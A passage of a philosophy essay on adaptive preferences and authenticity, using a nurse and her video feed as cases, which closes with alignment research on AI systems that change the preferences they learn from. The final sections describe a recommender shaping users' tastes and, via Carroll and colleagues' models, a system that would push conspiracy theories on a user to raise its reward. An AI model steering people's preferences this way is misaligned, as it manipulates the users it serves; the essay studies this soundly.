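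In another of Pettigrew's cases, a patient agrees to risky surgery because everything in her society, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only productive lives are worth living. Nobody threatens her, but she has never had access to another way of thinking, so he regards her consent as less than fully effective too.

Pettigrew contrasts these people with Holt, who has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people in many ways, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt agrees to have a child just to avoid the penalties. Raising the child then changes what Holt values. Holt used to find games with children dull and repetitive and thought correcting their behaviour was authoritarian, but now sees the games as part of forming a bond and the correction as helping the child find out who to be. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent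 is fully effective, even though injustice helped cause the preference behind it.

He says the difference is attention. He compares Holt to M, a woman in an example by the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. M at first finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar and undignified, but after thinking about D more carefully, she comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Like M, Holt comes to see something differently by attending closely to it.

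For Pettigrew, how a preference was formed matters because some influences leave a person less room for agency than others. Someone threatened with harm for having the wrong preferences has little room to decide what to prefer. A one-sided education may leave her that room but not the resources to use it. Forcing her into long contact with something, even if it is unjust to do so, leaves her much freer to make up her own mind about it.

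This test improves on Enoch's criterion because it accounts for cases that he has to treat as exceptions. The kidnapped pianist spent years attending to a piano, and the activist spent years working alongside other people and found out what that was like. Nobody threatened either of them for failing to enjoy it. The hungry woman's preference looks different if she formed it because her community punishes wives who eat properly.

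### Attention that leaves room to disagree

But the nurse has also had long contact with the videos she watches for two hours a night, and she has come to like spending her evenings that way. If attention can make Holt's new preference authentic, we need to know why it doesn't do the same for hers.

The difference can't be that she didn't choose what to pay attention to, because Holt didn't freely choose parenthood either, and a crying baby is at least as hard to ignore as a notification. It also can't be that she neglected the alternative, since Holt pays little attention to childless life while raising a child. Both of them knew the alternative well beforehand.

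A better answer is that Holt learned something, by looking again at imaginative play and finding that an earlier view of it had left something out. In the experiments on reward and attention, people's eyes kept going to a colour that had once earned them money, but looking at it taught them nothing new about it. Much scrolling is probably like this. After 300 videos of people restoring old furniture, the nurse may have become attached to the feed without seeing anything in it that she missed at first. But if she has become fascinated by joinery, she has learned something by paying attention, as Holt did, and the fact that an algorithm chose the first video shouldn't count against her.

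It also matters whether a person could have reached the opposite conclusion. Holt could have attended closely to the child and decided that imaginative play is dull. But a feed that is moreish in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's sense keeps the nurse's attention on the videos and gives her no pause to judge them. Pettigrew doesn't discuss feeds, but she seems to lose the room for agency that he cares about.

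These differences are matters of degree, and they don't rule out rationalisation in Holt's case. A parent who can't give the child back has a strong motive to find parenthood rewarding. Some of Holt's new appreciation could be sour grapes about the life that is no longer available, or could arise because people tend to value things more once they have chosen them. Pettigrew lists such rationalisation among the ways preferences form, and real parents presumably both learn and rationalise. Holt can point to particular things about the child's play that someone else could observe, which is a useful sign of learning, though the experiments on choice blindness show that people can also invent such details.

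### Nobody chooses their first values

Historical tests compare a person's later goals with her earlier values or ambitions, as in the cases of Beth and the nurse. But those earlier values and ambitions have a history too. If a value is someone's own only when she formed it on the basis of other values that were already her own, we can trace the chain back to early childhood, when she had no values of her own. Nobody would then have authentic values.

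Mele's solution is to rule out bad histories without requiring a good one. He tests the idea on *instant agents*, imaginary beings who come into existence with adult minds. One of them, Athena, appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and she can shed any of the values if she wants to. In 1995 Mele saw no reason why she couldn't hold her values autonomously. He isn't sure such a being is possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson would have said she had no thoughts, because she had no past to give them content. But if she is possible, a person can have values of her own without having acquired them in any particular way.

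Mele also describes "minutelings". Scientists grow a human body, keep it unconscious for years, then give it a copy of an ordinary adult's mind, including false memories. After that, it lives for a minute at most. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is morally responsible for its first decision. I am also unsure, and I'm not confident that intuitions about minutelings tell us much about nurses.

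Children are a more useful test case. The philosopher Michael McKenna suggests that the values a child starts with are "dumb luck", so when he first becomes slightly responsible for what he does, it can't matter how he acquired them. Mele disagrees, and imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is just reaching that stage. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to another child. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey hadn't chosen his old values, but he had modest control over them because he had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it.

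Mele is writing about blame, but the same idea helps with authenticity. A girl may start the cello at seven because her school has one to spare. At ten she tries football and goes back to the cello, at thirteen she nearly quits, and at sixteen she decides to practise properly. The goal gradually becomes more her own as she gets chances to drop it and the ability to use them.

If someone creates a being that is already an adult, it might never get such chances. Mele considers a devil who creates an agent with values that the agent endorses but can't shed. The agent had no earlier control over its mind for the devil to bypass, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots. Even a robot that learns needs a built-in objective to give it a motive to learn. They argue that if the robot can't shed that objective, it isn't autonomous, however conscious and reflective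 it may be.

A familiar objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that autonomy depends on how someone was shaped, not whether they were. But they accept that compulsion in Mele's sense doesn't need an agent behind it. In that case, evolution seems to have compelled us to dislike pain and want food, since we didn't choose these desires and hardly any adult can shed them. To count humans but not robots as autonomous, they would have to show that a robot's objective controls its other goals much more completely than these desires control ours.

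In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that if artificial intelligence systems came to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it could be permissible to design robots that want to serve human ends. The historical tests don't clearly favour either view. Unlike the dean, the designers haven't overridden any earlier values, and a servant might still want to serve after learning why it does, so the influence needn't be covert. Enoch's criterion would count against the design if the design were unjust, but the reasoning would be circular if the only injustice were the loss of autonomy. Bales's argument looks strongest if the servant can never give up its wish to serve.

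### Four possible pasts for the nurse

The nurse prefers nursing to medicine and endorses that preference. Here are four ways she might have formed it, with what each criterion would imply.

| What happened | Free of covert influence (Colburn)? | Free of the relevant injustice (Enoch)? | Enough room for her agency (Pettigrew)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bursary fund ran out of money. She watched the doctors on her ward and decided that she would hate their job. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
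| The fund ran out of money. Wanting to be a doctor hurt, and without noticing it she began to run medicine down. | No | Yes | Unclear |
| The trustees unjustly excluded her, and managers punished nurses who still talked about medicine. She knowingly trained herself to stop wanting it. | Yes | No | No |
| The trustees unjustly excluded her. With no way off the ward, she paid closer attention to nursing and came to love it. | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

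In the second case, Pettigrew's account gives no clear result because he considers only unjust social pressures. In the last case, Enoch could say either that injustice shaped her preference or that she resembles the kidnapped pianist.

The second and third cases show why relying on one criterion would be a mistake. If the nurse fools herself after a genuine shortage of money, nobody has wronged her, but she is wrong about why she no longer wants to be a doctor. If she gives up medicine to stay out of trouble, she fully understands why she did so. Both histories seem to make her preference less her own, but for different reasons. Christman's test might not distinguish between any of the four cases, since in each one she could learn exactly how her preference was formed and still say that she is happy where she is.

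The historical tests are easier to pass in the cello case. As far as we know, nobody violated her rights. She could probably cut down if she tried, since many people in the experiment on phone limits did, so it is hard to say that she is stuck with the habit in Mele's sense. The best reason to doubt that losing the cello was her own doing is that the feed left her so few moments to consider it.

Applying these tests requires finding out what happened, and the nurse may report her past no more reliably than the Ontario smokers reported theirs. Her letters to friends might show when she stopped wanting to be a doctor and what she was saying about medicine at the time. In the cello case, her phone may still have a record of the hours she spent on the feed, but not of the evenings when she would otherwise have thought of playing.

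## Testing a goal by its content or by the options behind it

When a person's past is hard to reconstruct, we can use substantive tests, which are based on what she wants and what else she could have had. These tests draw heavily on arguments about poverty, where people's contentment often seems a poor guide to what they should get.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring people's well-being by their happiness or by how many of their desires they fulfil. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless can score well on both measures if he has learned to want only what he is likely to get and to "take pleasure in small mercies" (Sen, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although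 widows were among the most deprived people in the region. A government that relied on these answers would have directed medical care to the widowers. Sen's objection is about welfare and doesn't depend on whether the widows' desires were their own.

Martha Nussbaum met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. They differ from Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he disparaged them. Nussbaum doesn't object to all adaptation, since a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird saves himself a lifetime of frustration. To distinguish the child from the women, she thinks we need "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" (quoted in Terlazzo 2014, *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*).

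### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's theory centres on a list of ten *capabilities*, or real opportunities to do or be something that matters in any human life. They include bodily health, freedom from assault, education, play, planning one's own life and having a say in politics. She holds that governments should secure these for everyone, including people who don't ask for them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that this goes against many preferences women seem to have about their own lives, but argues that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy.

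Nussbaum thinks that when a society makes its choices, it shouldn't count a habitual preference for doing without political rights, but should count an equally habitual preference for having them. This makes more sense as a rule about what governments should offer than as a test of whether a preference is the person's own, since habit produced both preferences. A woman who has the vote can still choose not to use it, but a woman without it has no such choice. So Nussbaum's main claim, like Sen's, isn't about authenticity.

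Someone could still turn her list into a test of authenticity by holding that a goal is never a person's own if it means rejecting one of these goods. Enoch objects that good content doesn't make a preference someone's own. If the dean who had Beth brainwashed had used the same method to make a cruel colleague kind, the colleague's new values would be admirable but not her own. Bad content doesn't rule out autonomy either. If a woman goes hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a society where nobody expects it of her, Enoch thinks her situation isn't ideal but sees no failure of autonomy. Our unease about the original hungry woman depends on the oppressive community around her, which a test of content ignores.

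The list is also too coarse to test most goals. People can have everything on it without being doctors, so the nurse passes the test whichever of the four histories was hers. She would fail only if she had stopped wanting something much more basic, such as any say in how she spends her working life.

### Harmful preferences that may still be one's own

The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences partly by their content, but she doesn't treat the problem as a lack of autonomy. She defines an adaptive preference, in a passage quoted by LibreTexts, as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that didn't favour flourishing, and that we don't think the person would have formed in conditions that did.

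Elster and Khader use "adaptive preference" to mean different things. A fox with plenty of other food can flourish without grapes, so by Khader's definition his preference isn't adaptive. The nurse can flourish on her ward, so hers probably isn't either, even if she soured on medicine because she couldn't afford it. The hungry woman's preference is adaptive in Khader's sense, whether or not she ever wanted a larger share of the food.

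Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that if we treat adaptive preferences as non-autonomous, we fail to identify the preferences that intuitively seem adaptive, and we give public institutions poor guidance. The hungry woman may reason as carefully as anyone and endorse her choice. A development worker who attributes her choice to a lack of autonomy might send her to a critical thinking course when she needs food. If Khader is right, a preference can harm someone and still be her own, and the harm is reason enough to talk to her about it.

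The last part of the definition relies on a guess about a life the woman never led, a problem that hypothetical endorsement also had. But a rough guess is often enough. Few people who could eat properly would choose to go hungry every day, whereas many nurses would still choose nursing if they had a bursary.

### What else the person could have chosen

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food but can hardly move, so he can decide only things like whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagines a woman on a small desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her choices are matters of life and death, and she makes them with great skill, but she never gets to think about anything except escaping. Raz argues that neither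 is autonomous.

Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. To be adequate, the options must be numerous enough, varied enough and good enough. Neither the man in the pit, who has only trivial options, nor the hunted woman, who has only desperate ones, has an adequate range.

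Raz holds that autonomy requires more than a choice between good and evil, because it is valuable only in pursuit of the good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this too strong. Enoch thinks that a person who actively chooses the least bad of several bad options shapes her life in a way that she wouldn't if she had merely ended up with it. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. This might be true of a bookkeeper who has made honesty part of how she lives by not stealing from her employer when she could. That would be harder if stealing were impossible.

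After the bursary closed, the nurse could still have trained as a midwife, taught, moved to another hospital or left the profession, so she seems to meet Raz's condition of having an adequate range of options. But Raz was asking what makes a life autonomous, and someone with an adequate range of options could still fool herself about one of them.

In *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo applies the idea to particular preferences. She argues that a preference is autonomous only if the person developing it was exposed to alternatives that were both live and valuable. For example, a school that describes university life to girls whom no university will admit gives them a valuable alternative that isn't live. This condition concerns only the alternatives, so a preference with any content could meet it.

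Suppose three women all believe that girls shouldn't go to school. The middle column below applies a reading of Nussbaum on which a preference is adaptive if deprivation keeps someone from valuing a good on Nussbaum's list. Terlazzo thinks this reading fits Nussbaum's work best.

| | Content alone | Content and deprivation | Live and valuable alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never had the chance to go to school and has never questioned her belief. | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |
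| She never had the chance as a girl. She could study now, has thought hard about it and still holds the belief. | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| She went to school, thought hard about it and came to hold the belief. | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |

Terlazzo thinks the middle column treats the second woman unfairly. Her belief stops being adaptive only if she gives it up, while the third woman keeps her authority over the same belief because she was luckier as a child. Under the options test, both women can keep the belief. This seems fairer, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are valuable, and the woman's community may disagree with that decision.

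The test is harder to apply to the nurse because it is unclear which alternatives matter. If any worthwhile career counts, she passes easily, since she could have become a midwife. But she prefers nursing to medicine, and medicine was the one career that wasn't available. If the test requires that option, she fails, but so does the child who gave up wanting to fly. By that standard, no preference formed by adapting to a closed option could be autonomous, even if nothing else had gone wrong.

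Terlazzo has also sketched a version that tests whether people would be very unlikely to want their preference if they reflected on it in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's would then point to likely obstacles, such as hunger or a lack of schooling, without implying that anyone who rejects an item is wrong about what is good. This brings back hypothetical endorsement, with better circumstances in place of a calm moment. This test is harder to run, because testers have to find out what someone would think after years of enough food and schooling, which is easiest to do by providing them.

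### Standing in relation to other people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, feminist philosophers typically reject the idea of an "atomistic" self, cut off from social relations, and the associated ideal of the self-made man. Some go further and argue that a person's relations with others partly determine whether she is autonomous.

Marina Oshana's best-known example is a woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban. She was once a successful physician, but she has sincerely embraced a life of obedience because she believes it is holy. She can no longer earn a living, travel as she likes or safely change her mind. Oshana says the woman isn't autonomous because other people now control her life, even if she chose it freely and is happy in it.

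This judgement is plausible, but it concerns sovereignty more than authenticity. The physician could hold her faith as authentically as Enoch's Christian Scientist does, even though her husband and the authorities have the last word on nearly everything she does. The nurse does much better on Oshana's test because she can resign, complain or move to another city, and her preference for nursing doesn't affect those options.

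Khader (2020) points out that feminist theorists have different intuitions about views on which oppressive conditions themselves limit self-direction. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others, including Oshana, see her as a central example of how racism reduces it. They may be judging different things, since she could have firm goals of her own and still have to fight to live by them.

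Natalie Stoljar's argument is more directly about people's reasons, and uses the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women in California who had taken risks with contraception and later sought abortions. Many had weighed the benefits and drawbacks of using contraception, and would probably pass the usual tests of reflection and history. But one drawback they considered was that using it meant admitting they had planned to have sex, which respectable women weren't supposed to do. Stoljar thinks that many feminists would judge these women's choices non-autonomous because an oppressive norm influenced them, and that only a substantive theory can explain this judgement.

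Stoljar's approach could matter for the nurse. Suppose the nurse gave up medicine partly because she had absorbed the idea that men cure patients and women look after them. Even if she formed her preference without self-deception and with plenty of careers available, Stoljar would still find a problem with it. But oppressive norms influence a great many decisions, including what people wear and who cooks dinner. If any such influence ruled out autonomy, very few adults would have the basic autonomy we normally credit them with. The test is more convincing when the person wouldn't have made the choice without the norm.

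Cara Addleman made a newer proposal at the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* (2026). It belongs to republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy that holds people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's unchecked power. Addleman argues that republicans miss the injustice in adaptive preferences if they avoid taking a view about the good life, but end up treating domination as just another word for harm if they take one. Her solution is the concept of *second-order domination*, which exists when some social groups have disproportionate influence over how people's adaptive preferences form.

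Addleman compares such a group to a kind monarch who stops her subjects from dominating one another. She still dominates them all, because only she has the power to stop them. Similarly, men in a patriarchal society might have far more influence than women over what women come to want, even if no individual man bullies anyone.

This explains how shaping preferences can be unjust even when the results are pleasant. But it doesn't settle whether a particular preference is a person's own. If senior doctors had most of the influence over which ambitions seemed suitable for nurses, all the nurses would have a complaint, including one who had wanted to be a nurse since she was four. A supporter of the idea also has to say when influence becomes disproportionate, since parents, teachers and admired composers all shape what people want without asking them.

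### Bargains that look like adaptation

The philosopher H. E. Baber argues that many well-known examples of adaptive preference don't involve adaptation. One of Nussbaum's examples is a woman who didn't protest, although the brick kiln where she worked paid women less than men for heavier work. Baber replies that such people are usually making the best of a bad situation. The woman preferred a badly paid job to no job, and nothing suggests that she would have refused a man's wages. If so, we can explain what was wrong without a list of goods, because she wasn't getting what she wanted.

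The objection works well against examples that leave out the alternatives the person is comparing her situation with. It works less well against the example of the women in Andhra Pradesh, who apparently didn't feel deprived, though we would have to know what they said when someone offered them a better option.

According to LibreTexts, Khader warns that observers may misdiagnose people by mistaking an outside constraint for a fact about their psychology, misreading a trade-off between two goods, or failing to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. In the nurse's case, a careers adviser might think she lacks ambition when she lacks money, overlook that her current shifts let her look after her father, or assume that nobody clever could be happy as a nurse.

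The evidence is mixed on how common adaptation is among deprived people. Tania Burchardt analysed a study of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education, even among those who had the opportunity to. This could be adaptation, but a teenager from a poor family may also have better reasons to start earning. David Clark reviewed research on developing countries and found only limited support for the claim that poor people adapt.

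### People who are content with a disability

Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and Elizabeth Barnes objects when philosophers dismiss this as adaptation. If we reply that they have merely adapted, we assume that disability is bad for them, which is what their testimony was supposed to help us decide. Gay people also often face prejudice, yet few philosophers would now dismiss a gay man's contentment with being gay as adaptation to misfortune.

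Her objection is strong against a test of content, because whoever draws up the list has already decided whose satisfaction to believe. It is weaker against a test of options or history, which requires evidence of adaptation beyond the person's contentment.

*Disability, rationality, and justice* grants that routinely mistrusting members of underrepresented groups is a serious injustice. But people also adapt to mistreatment and say they are satisfied, so taking every such statement at face value could hide injustice. One way to respect both points is to ask about more than satisfaction. Some deaf people would turn down a treatment that gave them hearing, while the colostomy patients were content but would have traded years of life for a normal bowel. Believing what disabled people say means believing both groups, even though their answers differ. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* similarly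 recommends looking at how a patient's outlook and world have shaped each other, instead of judging one preference in isolation.

### Whether adaptation is the real problem

Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that we learn nothing about how much weight a preference should have from the fact that it is adaptive. For example, two women might both neglect their health to serve their husbands. The first grew up with no alternative, while the second had a good education and a career before joining a strict sect at 30. If the first woman gains little from getting what she wants because it ruins her health, so does the second. The preference is bad because of its content, whether or not it is adaptive.

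Dorsey's argument is strong about welfare but weaker about autonomy, because two equally harmful preferences could still differ in whether they are the person's own. The second woman chose her life when other lives were available, and Raz and Terlazzo would both count that in favour of her autonomy.

Even there, adaptation may matter less than it seems. Enoch partly agrees with Dorsey, since he thinks injustice makes a preference less autonomous but adaptation alone doesn't. If the teenager who gave up composing lets you take her musical instruments, you aren't stealing them, even though her preference for philosophy is adaptive. But if someone had lied to her about her talent to make her give up music, Enoch thinks her consent might not have its full force, even if you didn't know about the lie.

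### Respect, paternalism and the best bad option

Critics often say that substantive tests treat adults like children. Terlazzo argues that a state can disrespect its citizens either by forcing them to live against their convictions or by leaving them free but officially declaring those convictions false. Nussbaum avoids the first, because she asks governments to provide opportunities without making people use them, but Terlazzo argues that she doesn't avoid the second. For example, a woman may have thought carefully about genital cutting and sincerely prefer it. Even if the state lets her go ahead, it tells her that her considered view could never be compatible with a flourishing life, which makes it harder for her to trust her own judgement.

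This is a real drawback, but a state can't always avoid it. Terlazzo's own example of an official claim about moral truth is the statement in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal, which also implies that some citizens are wrong. She allows that other obligations may sometimes outweigh this kind of respect. Her options test should offend less often, because a government can say that a woman had too few choices without saying that she chose badly. Enoch makes a similar point about his own theory. When he says that the hungry woman's preference isn't fully autonomous, he is criticising her circumstances and the people responsible for them.

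Enoch extends this to *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone for her own good. He concludes that when injustice has shaped a choice, the usual autonomy-based reason not to interfere with it gets weaker and may disappear, a conclusion he calls dangerous. He compares this to helping a friend with a slightly foolish project. You have some reason to help because it's his project, but less if he took it up only because other people wronged him.

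But losing one reason against overriding a preference doesn't give anyone a reason to override it. Someone who wants to do so must still show that it would achieve some good that outweighs the remaining objections. The person may be entitled to the last word, for instance. An official may also be unable to tell an adapted preference from a sensible bargain, and Enoch warns that trying to find out may itself be wrong. For example, it is hard to imagine how the state could decently question a wife about why she really loves her husband.

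If a woman becomes a man's third wife because her community offers her nothing better, a ban takes away her best option and leaves the others as bad as before. Enoch says this would add insult to injury. He also points out that she consented to marrying rather than staying unmarried, but not to having only those two choices. So her consent is a reason not to ban the marriage, but it doesn't excuse the people who limited her options. He allows that fighting an oppressive system may occasionally require removing such an option anyway.

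The nurse's ten-year contract raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A hospital might refuse to let her sign because it thinks she has given up on becoming a doctor for bad reasons. If the contract pays more and the bursary is still closed, she loses the extra pay and gets no closer to medical school.

### Plenty of options and a harmless feed

These tests were mostly designed for people who have too little. The nurse, by contrast, has a cello, a television, a sister to ring and more videos than she could watch in a lifetime. There is also nothing wrong with watching people restore furniture. Play is on Nussbaum's list, and the nurse remains free to make music, so her viewing passes a test of content unless she watches so much that she loses sleep or stops seeing people. Khader's definition gives the same result, because people can flourish without a cello, though losing it may be sad.

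Raz's condition also looks easy to meet, though his examples suggest a problem. While the nurse scrolls through her feed, she chooses only whether to watch this video or the next one, which is about as small a choice as those of the man in the pit. Like the hunted woman, she may rarely get to think about anything else during that time. But nothing is hunting her, and she makes many larger decisions during the rest of the day, so her life resembles theirs only in the evenings, if at all.

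Shira Ahissar, at the same Society for Applied Philosophy conference as Addleman, argues that people can lack freedom in choosing information even when a great deal is available. The main limit is their *cognitive budget*, meaning how much they can take in. Suppose the nurse watches 40 videos in an evening and 38 are about furniture. If the company expands its library from one million videos to ten million, she gains nothing, because she will still see 40. On Ahissar's proposal, she would gain freedom if those 40 were more varied. Ahissar adds that we can't measure this freedom mainly by people's existing judgements, because information helps to form them. If the nurse now wants only furniture videos, that doesn't show a feed full of them gives her enough choice.

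The proposal is about forming judgements, not choosing hobbies, and variety could make the feed even harder to put down. A mixture of furniture, politics and cello recitals might keep the nurse on the sofa until one in the morning. For the cello, the feed's variety matters less than whether she gives any attention to things outside it.

Terlazzo's options test might capture this, depending on what makes an alternative live. If the nurse only has to be able to choose it, playing the cello is a live alternative every evening. If she also has to think of it as something she might do, it may have stopped being live months ago. The second reading fits her situation better, but it makes whether she had enough options depend on what occurred to her as well as on what was available. An outsider could then no longer check the test just by looking at her circumstances, which was much of its appeal.

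A person can also lose options because of where other people direct their attention. Wall argues that an environment that supports autonomy has to be conservative in some ways, and that this conflicts with welcoming every technological change. If half the players in the amateur orchestra stop coming because they spend their evenings on their phones, the orchestra may have to close. A cellist who has never owned a phone would then lose her chance to play in it, even though nothing had captured her own attention.

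The nurse keeps control of her life by Oshana's test, because she can delete the app and nobody will punish her. Addleman's idea raises a more serious objection to the feed, although Addleman wrote about social groups, not companies. A company that chooses what millions of people see every evening greatly influences what they come to want, and most of them have no say in how it does so. The company may mean well, like the kind monarch. The nurse could be happy with her evenings and still reasonably want some control over how it ranks her videos.

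## AI systems that infer people's goals while changing them

Even if the company gave the nurse a say in how it ranks her videos, its software would still have to estimate what she wants, mostly from what she watches. But the software chooses which videos to show her, so its evidence about her goals depends partly on its earlier estimates.

### How the loop works

Many AI systems treat people's choices as evidence of their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way of doing this, called *Boltzmann rationality*. It assumes that people usually choose what they prefer, and that they make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the others. The probability that a person chooses an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected value to her and *β* (beta) measures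 how reliably she picks the better option. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best option.

Suppose *β* is 1, and in January the app shows the nurse a furniture video next to a cello recital 100 times. She picks the furniture 60 times. With two options, the estimated difference in value is the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40), or about 0.4 in favor of furniture. The system starts filling her feed with furniture videos, and recitals appear rarely and lower on the screen. By April she picks furniture 80 times out of 100 when both appear. The estimated difference has risen to ln(80/20), or about 1.4, so the system shows her even fewer recitals.

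The formula treats the whole increase as evidence of her preferences. But she may only have stopped noticing the recitals, a problem studied in work on revealed attention. Three months of seeing furniture may also have changed her taste or taught her something about joinery. The April data fit all of these explanations, and any of them could be true without anyone at the company intending it.

More data about a person's behaviour wouldn't settle what her goals are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about systems that learn people's biases and preferences together. Even if such a system favours simple explanations, it can't rule out from her behaviour alone that she is trying to get what she wants least. It also needs an assumption about how her choices relate to her goals, and that assumption can't come from her behaviour.

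### Adaptation and unnoticed change

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) lists adaptive preferences among the ways AI can undermine authenticity. People may come to prefer what an algorithm selects for them to see, especially since they tend to favour suggestions from computers.

This stretches Elster's idea, because someone whose feed leaves out recitals can still search for them and may not know anything is missing. Her case is closer to neglect than to sour grapes. The study Prunkl cites is about anchoring, a different effect in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen.

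Prunkl classifies lost opportunities, such as those caused by racially biased algorithms in health care, separately, under agency. But they seem a more likely source of adaptive preferences in Elster's sense. If an admissions algorithm wrongly rejected the nurse from five medical schools, she might well decide that medicine was never for her. A careers website that learned from her next search would then show her nursing jobs.

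Prunkl concludes that we need to find out whether users endorse their decisions when they can reflect critically on them, since observing users isn't enough. Their answers would give the system evidence other than clicks, but the system would already have influenced the people answering.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors making a diagnosis. They propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could, at least in principle, become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They worry that many small, unnoticed shifts could leave a professional with values she never accepted, though the change might be limited to her own field.

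In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an AI writing assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. Their posts tended to lean the same way as the assistant, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30 percent when it contradicted that view. In another experiment, people classified medical images with help from a biased system and kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away.

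Neither experiment clearly shows a change in values. A misread image is an error, and an opinion about social media is at least partly a belief about its effects. The awareness condition is also easy to meet, since the researchers could have told participants about the bias in one sentence. Measuring how many participants dropped their new opinion after being told would be more informative, and it would be close to Colburn's test for covert influence.

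Buijsman and colleagues argue more persuasively that people can sometimes recover a lost skill once they stop using the AI system, but that someone whose values have changed may not want the old ones back.

### A reward function that changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the loop into mathematical form. Engineers usually train a system to maximise a fixed *reward function*, a rule that gives each step a number. In the newer model, the number also depends on the state of the person who is judging. It has five parts:

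- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as which videos are available.
- *Θ* (theta) is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her ratings.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the system's action.
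- *R* is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, which give the ratings a person in that state would assign.

Because *T* covers the person as well as the world, an action can change who does the rating. Take an invented example that lasts two evenings. On each evening, the app plays either ordinary furniture videos or a slick promotion for furniture restoring. The promotion makes the nurse a fan by the next morning, and an ordinary evening returns her to normal. She isn't a fan at the start. She would rate the evenings like this:

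| | Ordinary videos | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| When she isn't a fan | 1 | 0 |
| When she is a fan | 5 | 2 |

The system can add up her ratings in at least three ways. It can apply her initial preferences to both evenings, apply the preferences she has on each evening to that evening, or apply the preferences she has after the second evening to both.

| Plan for the two evenings | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
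|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary, promotion | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Promotion, ordinary | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Promotion, promotion | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two ordinary evenings are best by her initial preferences. The system should start with the promotion if it goes by her current preferences, because the promotion scores 0 that night but she gives the ordinary videos a 5 the next evening, as a fan. If it goes by her final preferences, it should show the promotion last, because she then looks back on both evenings as a fan and gives them 5 and 2.

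Both versions of the nurse think two ordinary evenings is the best plan. If she isn't a fan, she gives it 2 and every other plan at most 1. A fan would give it 10 and every other plan at most 7, but she never becomes a fan under that plan, so the 10 is never given. Scoring by current or final preferences therefore favors a promotion that neither version of her would choose, because fans give higher numbers. Carroll and colleagues also point out that adding up ratings from different selves assumes they use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

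### When the selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob would rate each session with the theories at −100 and each session without them at 10. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would rate a session with them at 100 and one without them at −100.

Over two sessions, scoring by current preferences favours leaving Bob alone, which earns 20, over showing him the theories both times, which earns −100 and then 100, a total of 0. Over three sessions, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100, so the system should convert him. Scoring by final preferences favours converting him even in a single session.

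Initial preferences protect Bob here only because he started as a sceptic. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best plan would be to keep him that way, and to win him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

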